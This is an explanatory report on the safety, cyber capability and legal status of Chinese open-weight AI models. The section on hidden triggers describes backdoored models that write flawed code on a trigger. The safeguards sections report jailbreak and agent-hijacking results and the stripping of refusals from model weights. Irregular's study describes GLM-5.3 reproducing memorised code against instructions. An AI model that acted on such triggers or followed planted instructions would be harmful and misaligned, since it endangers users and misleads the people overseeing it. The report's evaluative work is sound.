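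In Chinese, it scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI shows the Qwen3-Next-80B result only in a chart, but its description of R1-0528 implies that the Qwen model was no more censored overall than R1-0528.

Testing Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of its censorship. The difference between languages could have two causes. Chinese text on the internet has already been censored, so a model may learn the official view from its training data. Developers also have to satisfy Chinese regulators, who are likely to test models mainly in Chinese. CAISI's scores cannot separate these causes.

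The test covers only the Chinese government's talking points, so it doesn't show whether American models repeat the US government's. It also measures only whether a model agrees with those points, so a model that refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would presumably get a low score, even though its user would learn nothing about them.

In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as US models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates", which is some reason to examine how CAISI chose its questions. CAISI later enlarged the question set, so the two evaluations' scores are not comparable.

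Political bias could distort a news summary or a history lesson, but it would rarely affect how a model handles a refund request.

### Why testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger

A hidden trigger is a word, date or situation that makes a model behave differently than it otherwise would. For example, a model could write sound code for everyone except users who mention a certain company.

Testers can easily miss a trigger because there are so many possible inputs. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ possible three-token sequences. Trying all of them at a million per second would take almost 500 years. The trigger could also be longer, or depend on the meaning of a whole document.

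Testing a sample of ordinary prompts gives only limited reassurance. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each prompt, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 0.03% of similar prompts. At that rate, a service with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's assistant, could still have up to about 24 failures a day. The calculation also doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the test, and someone planting a trigger would choose one of those.

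In a 2024 experiment, a team at Anthropic showed that such triggers can work. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Investigators who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers, but nobody can yet predict everything a 397-billion-parameter model will do from its weights.

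The government assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 report no hidden trigger, but none describes a search for one. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China warned in November 2026 that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is also true of American models, and it is not evidence that anyone has planted a trigger.

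The best-known suspicious case in a released Chinese model involves DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time when requests were neutral, and about 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political line than deliberate sabotage.

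### Safeguards and hijacking

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests from users. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past these refusals. Developers also try to make agents ignore instructions from outsiders, such as a line in an incoming email telling the agent to forward the user's passwords. Security researchers call attacks that use such instructions agent hijacking.

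DeepSeek's models did badly on jailbreaking and agent hijacking in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

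Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI placed it in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attack. For each of four malicious tasks, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that kept devising new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is uncertain.

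GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. CAISI gave it 30 cybersecurity requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to work as an agent and develop an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). Security staff also develop exploits to test their own systems, so a model that refused every such task would be less useful to them.

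GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test does not measure how much they would help someone with bad intentions.

The comparison between GLM-5.2 and the closed US models is also uneven. The US models ran with their developers' extra safeguards, which can include separate programs that screen requests. GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a customer's own server, although a careful company could add a screening program. The results therefore reflect what a user gets, but they do not show how Z.ai's refusal training compares with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

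#### American open-weight models have the same weakness

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, whichever country the model comes from. The House committees estimated the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI's testers used only prompts in their jailbreak tests, so CAISI treats the results as the minimum a malicious user could achieve.

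The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same point about open-weight models in general. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it says that after a release, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or improve the safeguards on every copy. This applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to Qwen.

CAISI included gpt-oss in its DeepSeek evaluation, but the 8% jailbreak figure combines all the US models, so it does not show whether American open-weight models resist jailbreaks better than Chinese ones.

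CAISI published separate scores for hacking ability. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scored 42.2 on CVE-Bench and 49.5 on Cybench, two cybersecurity benchmarks, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 and 40.0. Each model led on one benchmark, and the closed model GPT-5 beat both by a wide margin. The risk from hacking by open-weight models was therefore not specific to Chinese ones in late 2025. It became more specific to them in 2026, as Chinese developers released more capable models.

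### How well Chinese models can hack

AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It based the newer estimate on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or analysing an unfamiliar program, and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

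The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new.

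The open-weight models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a limited budget could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude, which could partly make up for V4 Pro's lower ability. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

#### Kimi K3

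The British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had published the weights. They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average score on ExploitBench.

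| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in "The Last Ones" | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI also report that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best publicly released closed models. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

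The size of K3's deficit depends on the US models used for comparison. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, not far below the 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier. Most of the gap to 76% came from very recent US progress. The closed models also had their extra protection switched off for the test, so ordinary customers could not have used their full ability.

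The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path an attacker could follow. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a bigger advance. Z.ai announced on 14 August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity to date.

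Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Their employer, Anthropic, had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because it had the same ability. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude.

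Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but other testers also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

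Irregular's study also gives a reason to doubt some high scores. In a separate test, the company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this is a problem with the test as well as with GLM-5.3. The model's failure to follow the instruction is a more practical concern for a company that wants to let an agent work unsupervised.

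The House committees concluded from GLM-5.3 that people could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied partly on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. However, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic looked mainly at building exploits and Epoch AI combined several skills. A shorter lag in exploits alone would still give defenders less time to repair their software.

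In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models from a bank's own computers would not have made it safer from this attacker.

Open weights also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models in July to fend off an attack by OpenAI models acting autonomously. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

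### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory concerns how the companies obtained training data, which is a separate question from whether their models are safe to run.

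For Qwen3.5, the three agencies' most important new claim is that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' programming and customer-service conversations, among other skills. Anthropic had accused Alibaba only of distillation after Qwen3.5's February release. Distillation in late 2025 could have helped Qwen3.5, although the agencies attribute the improvement to the Qwen family in general.

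The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. This goes further than Lambert and Brand, who think distillation can save a few months in a particular skill. The agencies also say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This error makes the advisory's exact dates less reliable, including those for Alibaba, though it does not disprove the accusation.

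The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so text copied from Claude would contain few good examples of hacking. But this need not hold a company back for long. The agencies also accuse Z.ai of distilling American models, yet its next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model at hacking.

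The agencies advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied text is less useful. If Chinese developers trained on those responses without noticing, the resulting faults could end up in open-weight models that American companies download.

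## The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba a "Chinese military company". The legal definition can include a company that sells nothing to China's armed forces. The listing bars Alibaba from Pentagon contracts, but private companies may still buy its services and anyone may download Qwen. The listing matters most to companies that sell to the Pentagon products containing a Qwen model.

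### Who counts as a Chinese military company

In Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to identify the Chinese military companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. The Pentagon must update the list at least once a year until the end of 2030. It publishes the unclassified part in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and since December 2024 it has had to justify each company's inclusion. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the decisions about the list in 2026.

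The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that the law first requires a company to provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. Few companies would fail that requirement. To be listed, a company must also meet one of two tests.

A company meets one test for listing if a specified Chinese state body owns or controls it, directly or indirectly, or if the company acts as the body's agent or is "affiliated with" it. Congress added affiliation in December 2024 and defined it as being "in close formal or informal association". The specified bodies include the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the police and the intelligence services. They also include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates internet companies, and SASAC, the commission that supervises state-owned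 companies.

The other test is whether the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) quotes a Pentagon press release that describes the policy as a way for the PLA to acquire technology from companies and universities that "appear to be civilian entities". A company can qualify by knowingly accepting state help through programmes linked to military planning, by holding a military production licence, or by operating in a military-civil fusion zone. Affiliation with the PLA or MIIT also counts, so a close association with MIIT can matter under either test.

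The US Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) allows listed companies to request removal by emailing a detailed explanation with evidence, but it sets no deadline for the Pentagon to answer. The drone maker DJI petitioned for removal after the Pentagon listed it in 2022, but the Pentagon refused and listed it again.

A company can also sue. Courts can set aside a government decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because officials misread the evidence, or if it violates the constitutional right to due process. But judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on national security, and the Pentagon may show them classified evidence that the company cannot see.

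### From a letter to a listing

On 7 October 2025, Feinberg wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees that the Pentagon should add several companies to the list. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba was among them. The letter came four months before Alibaba released Qwen3.5, so the model cannot have been the original reason for the listing.

Also in November, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the accusation, and Alibaba called it completely false.

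On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon released an updated list that included Alibaba. About an hour later, the Federal Register took it down at the Pentagon's request. Officials gave no public explanation. President Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing that spring, and the Pentagon published the final list a few weeks after the summit. It may have delayed the list to avoid a quarrel before the meeting.

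Another possible reason is a disagreement about two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT. The February version appeared to drop both, while the June version kept them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only notable difference between the two versions. The justification for listing the drug-services company WuXi AppTec was identical in both, although the Pentagon's internal report on WuXi is dated 29 May. The Pentagon may have had an earlier draft of the report in February, or it may have written up its reasons after it had already decided.

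The Pentagon posted the final list on 8 June and published it in the Federal Register two days later. News reports and law firms give different totals because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 188 | All entities on the June list, including subsidiaries |
| About 80 | Main entries in the notice, many of which also name subsidiaries |
| 65 | Additions since January 2025: 17 parent companies, including Alibaba, and 48 subsidiaries |
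| 54 | Additions minus the ten entities that the Pentagon removed |

Tang's Associated Press report, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), gives the total of 188, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) gives the 65 additions. *An Updated 1260H List* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, starts from 134 entities in 2025 and counts a net increase of 54. Subtracting ten removals from WilmerHale's 65 gives 55, so the two counts differ by one entity. The Takshashila Institution also counts 154 firms on the February list, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly identical June list of 188 unless the February figure leaves out some subsidiaries.

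### What the Pentagon alleges and how Alibaba replies

The Pentagon's published case against Alibaba is two sentences long. According to the notice, Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC", and it is a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT. The notice does not describe either relationship. The Pentagon gives the same two grounds for listing Baidu and the AI company SenseTime. Its case against Tencent is more serious in one respect, since it claims an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

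Nothing in Alibaba's entry concerns AI models, the PLA or the conduct described in the White House memo. The Pentagon may have left out classified evidence, or it may have chosen the grounds that were easiest to defend. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct, or that Alibaba has worked for China's armed forces.

Alibaba rejects the listing. A spokesperson said the company is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). The company sued the Pentagon in San Jose, California, in the week of 22 June, arguing that the decision had no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon's process was unfair. Alibaba says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions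 tied to China blacklist*, Reuters, 2026).

Alibaba's reply only partly answers the Pentagon's case, because a company with no military customers could still have a close association with MIIT. What counts as a close association is harder to settle, since MIIT regulates China's internet industry and every large internet company has to deal with it. If ordinary regulation were enough, the definition would cover most of the Chinese technology companies that operate in the United States. The Pentagon would presumably need to show something more, such as joint projects or a role in the ministry's planning.

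The list also omits several leading Chinese AI developers. It names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai or MiniMax, whose models often matched or beat Qwen in 2026.

### How other companies have fared in court

When the June list came out, WilmerHale noted that the Pentagon had so far defended its listings successfully under the deferential standard that courts apply. In August, three rulings went at least partly against the Pentagon.

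| Company | Date (2026) | Ruling | Effect on the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec | 7 August | The Pentagon probably misread its evidence | Suspended while the case continues |
| DJI | 14 August | The lower court must reconsider one of four arguments | Stays in force |
| Hesai | 18 August | The Pentagon should have let the company respond first | Stays in force |

#### WuXi AppTec

WuXi, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, won the clearest victory. The Pentagon had concluded that a state-owned Chinese aircraft group owned 5.32% of WuXi, but the Pentagon's sources reported that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the holdings of one of the group's investment funds. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

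The Pentagon had also treated WuXi as a research partner of a military hospital and of universities under a defence agency. It relied on a Chinese table of approved drug studies, which listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same table showed that the University of Michigan had applied to run a study at a hospital linked to one of those universities. Judge James Boasberg remarked that, by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

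Boasberg also questioned whether "indirect affiliation" has any basis in the law. He thought "directly or indirectly" most naturally applies to ownership and control, not affiliation, but he did not decide the point. If other judges agree with his reading, the Pentagon would lose one of its two published grounds for listing Alibaba, unless it could show a direct affiliation.

The Pentagon may list WuXi again despite the ruling if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why that evidence meets the legal test.

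#### DJI

DJI's appeal shows how little public evidence the Pentagon may need. The Pentagon mainly relied on a news article to conclude that DJI had received help from the Chinese government. The article described benefits available to 1,636 officially recognised "National Enterprise Technology Centers", including DJI. DJI replied that the article did not show it had received any of those benefits. Judge Garcia (2026) found the Pentagon's inference reasonable in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*.

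The appeals court also rejected DJI's complaint that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said had the same recognition. The Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before it lists one, so Alibaba would probably gain little by naming unlisted companies that also deal with MIIT.

DJI won on one point. Both sides agreed that a military-civil fusion contributor must actually contribute to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how DJI did so, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons, which courts may not do. The lower court can now examine the classified explanation.

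This argument could help Alibaba, because the notice's only basis for calling the company a contributor is its affiliation with MIIT. But the appeals court merely assumed that the law requires a separate contribution, so the government could still argue in another case that affiliation is enough.

#### Hesai

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won its due process claim. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same appeals court held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The Pentagon can skip this step only for a specific reason, such as a real danger that the company would hide its ties. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

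DJI had lost its own due process claim four days earlier because it made a different argument, that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade. This was implausible, since DJI is the world's leading drone maker. Hesai instead cited the law that automatically excludes listed companies from certain government contracts. Alibaba can make the same argument, since that law applies to it too.

These rulings give Alibaba a fair chance of forcing the Pentagon to explain or repeat its decision. Its chances of getting off the list for good are harder to judge. WuXi won because the Pentagon made specific mistakes, and the two sentences about Alibaba do not show whether it made similar ones. All three rulings also come from courts in Washington, so the judge in San Jose may find them persuasive but does not have to follow them.

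### Alibaba's victory over the lobbying ban

Alibaba has so far won only on a side issue. Since 30 June 2026, a separate law has barred the Pentagon from contracting with a company if it, its parent or a subsidiary uses a lobbyist who also works for a listed company. A lobbying firm with both Alibaba and an arms maker as clients therefore had to drop one of them.

All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped the company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). A source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba itself had fired dozens of them. Either way, Alibaba lost most of its help in Washington just as it began to fight the listing.

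The San Jose judge granted a temporary reprieve in early July while she considered whether the ban was constitutional. On 26 October she issued a preliminary injunction against enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklist* (2026). Lobbyists can work for both Alibaba and Pentagon contractors while the lawsuit continues. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD filed a similar challenge in September, arguing that the ban violates their freedom of speech.

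The injunction did not remove Alibaba from the list or lift the ban on Pentagon contracts.

### What the listing restricts

The listing's main legal effects are limits on what the Pentagon may buy. It does not impose sanctions or make it illegal to trade with Alibaba, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026).

| Restriction | Starts | What the Pentagon may not do |
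|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts | 30 June 2026 | Sign, renew or extend a contract with Alibaba or a company it controls |
| Shared lobbyists | 30 June 2026 | Contract with companies that use Alibaba's lobbyists (suspended by the October injunction) |
| Indirect purchases | 30 June 2027 | Buy goods or services that include ones Alibaba produced or developed, except as components |

Morrison Foerster gives only the 2026 date for both purchasing bans, but WilmerHale and Reuters say the indirect ban starts in 2027. Baptista and Chen's source feared that the indirect ban would remove Chinese products from defence supply chains completely. But WilmerHale notes an exception that lets the Pentagon buy products or parts containing components from a listed company.

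The Department of Homeland Security also may not contract with listed companies or give them grants, and the Department of Energy may not give them certain grants and loans.

American investors may still trade Alibaba's New York-listed shares. That would change if the Treasury put Alibaba on a separate list of companies in China's "military-industrial complex", whose shares Americans generally may not buy or sell. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a Pentagon listing makes this more likely. A Treasury listing does not follow automatically, though. The defence act for 2026 gives the President two years to report to Congress on whether any company on the Pentagon's list belongs on the Treasury's.

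American companies that sell to Alibaba face a similar uncertainty. The listing does not by itself require them to get an export licence, but the Commerce Department has treated an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag", meaning that an exporter should check whether the buyer supports military work. A supplier of chips or software might decide that the sale is not worth the extra checks.

A listing can damage a company's reputation before any legal ban takes effect. Within weeks of WuXi's listing, customers had paused projects, cancelled contracts and moved work to competitors, although most were under no legal duty to do so. One supplier suspended shipments. Two customers that ended or moved projects said they needed to keep or obtain government funding. Alibaba has less to lose because it does most of its business in China, while WuXi earned about 70% of its revenue from American customers.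 Alibaba still told the court that it was losing backers in the United States.

Some officials want the list to have this effect. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the June additions "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people", according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). China objected and on 22 June imposed sanctions on ten American military-related companies.

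### What it means for people who use Qwen

#### Downloading the weights

The listing does not prohibit anyone from downloading Qwen3.5 or running it on their own servers. The purchasing bans apply to the Pentagon's contracts, and downloading free weights does not involve one. The listing also does not cancel the model's Apache 2.0 licence.

The listing therefore has little legal effect on a company like Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers and pays Alibaba nothing. Even the Treasury's list would not affect the weights, because it restricts trade in a company's securities. The lawyers, insurers or customers of a company using Qwen might still object to a model from a "Chinese military company", as WuXi's customers objected to its services. But a language model is usually much easier to replace than a drug manufacturer, so a nervous company could more easily drop Qwen, and return to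 it if Alibaba won its case.

#### Buying the hosted service

Private companies may continue to buy Qwen3.5-Plus from Alibaba's cloud, but the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security may not, because that would mean signing a contract with Alibaba or one of its subsidiaries.

How the bans apply is less clear for a defence contractor that pays for the hosted service only for its own office work. Both purchasing bans, created by Section 805 of the 2024 defence act, concern what the Pentagon receives, which would not normally include an assistant that summarises the contractor's internal meetings. But if the contractor used the service to produce a report it was selling to the Pentagon, officials could argue from mid-2027 that the report included a service from Alibaba.

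#### Selling the Pentagon a product built on Qwen

Until 30 June 2027, Section 805 does not stop an American company from selling the Pentagon a product that contains Qwen, unless Alibaba controls the company. After that date, whether such a sale is allowed depends on how the Pentagon and the courts apply rules written for ordinary goods and services to model weights.

A supplier could argue that the model is only a component. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon truck maintenance software that uses a small Qwen model to turn mechanics' notes into searchable records. The model is then much like a Chinese chip inside an American radio, which the exception would allow.

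The argument is weaker if the Pentagon is mainly buying the model. A chatbot that is just Qwen with a new name and a simple interface looks more like an Alibaba product than an American product with an Alibaba part. Classification is harder if the supplier has retrained the model extensively, because it could claim to have developed something new even though Alibaba would still have done most of the work that produced the weights. The rulings on WuXi, DJI, Hesai and the lobbying ban do not address this problem.

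The exception for components may not be enough. WilmerHale mentions other defence laws that use the list to restrict purchases of particular products, including AI applications. A supplier would also have to comply with those laws, which may not contain the same exception. The House committees' November proposals would go further and generally bar contractors from using Chinese models in government work.

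A defence contractor could also include Alibaba's work in a product without realising it if a software supplier built on Qwen without telling its customers, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's model. Contractors that want to sell to the Pentagon after June 2027 therefore have good reason to ask their software suppliers now which models they use.

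## Open-weight strategy in China and the United States

The House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash concluded that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. China's leaders do encourage companies to publish their models, but government policy cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba published only some of its largest models in 2026. American developers also published some models and withheld others, under a very different government.

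### Beijing's support for open models

The Chinese government promoted open software well before Qwen existed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, which encouraged open and collaborative innovation. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 added support for open-source communities and for sharing software, hardware designs and datasets.

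In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which make the wide use of AI a national goal. They set targets for science, industry, public services and government, and call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Xi Jinping personally backed the policy in July 2026 at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he urged China and the world to encourage "open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". Lambert and Brand took this as a direct commitment to openness as a strategy, though one without a detailed plan.

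Public money supports the policy too. Ngor Luong, an analyst for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes the subsidies in *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper published five weeks after Alibaba released Qwen3.5. According to Luong, the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. The state also subsidizes some customers' use of models.

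Most of these subsidies help closed models as much as open ones. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running any model, and customers can spend their subsidies on closed services. The investments in open-source AI are better evidence of a preference for openness, but they are small compared with what a leading developer spends.

Luong notes that the number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The faster Chinese growth fits the policy, but the timing also fits other causes. Beijing had encouraged open-source AI since at least 2017, yet rapid growth began only after OpenAI showed that chatbots could attract a mass market and Meta published a model others could imitate.

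### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that open models give China an advantage that US chip controls do not affect. Luong attributes this advantage to two feedback loops, one among software developers and one in factories.

The digital loop begins when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. Other developers adapt the model to new tasks and publish their versions. The original company and its rivals learn from this work and build better models, which attract more developers. ByteDance, for example, trained an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters to describe videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Luong adds that open releases help new companies attract staff, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong.

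The physical loop begins when factories, logistics companies and robot makers use such models. Their cameras and machines produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Engineers use this data to improve the models, and companies then use the improved models for more tasks, which produce more data. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras helped AI inspect products. The factory reduced its equipment repair rate by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year.

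Small models connect the two loops. A factory can retrain an open model for one inspection task within days, using much less computing than a developer needs to train a leading model. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can do most of the routine work inside AI agents at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the cost. US export controls limit the chips that companies need for the largest training runs but do little to stop a factory from retraining a small model. Luong concludes that China could therefore gain an industrial advantage even if its best models remain behind American ones.

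The large number of Qwen derivatives shows that the digital loop exists, but companies outside China benefit too. Anysphere built a product on Moonshot's model, and Thinking Machines used text from another. DeepSeek, in turn, based some of its small R1 models on Meta's Llama, and Jin and colleagues find that Chinese developers use American open models extensively. Because open releases help whoever is quickest to build on them, they give China an advantage over the United States only if Chinese companies are quicker.

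The physical loop has a more serious gap, because a downloaded model sends no data back to its developer. A factory's records can improve its own copy of the model, but they don't help Alibaba unless the factory shares them. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data and that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered". Some sharing does take place, as the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training datasets. The Guangdong case is weaker evidence, because Luong does not say that the factory used an open model or that anyone outside it benefited from its data.

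Figures on everyday use also give reason for caution. Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in China were using AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, although Microsoft had poorer data on China. RAND, an American research organisation, found that US chatbots received 93% of visits to leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025. Neither figure measures AI use in factories, so the physical loop may still prove important. That forecast is reasonable, but few examples support it so far.

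### How chip controls favour open weights

The US government first restricted particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 it limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese developers still had access to some Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, for V3 and R1.

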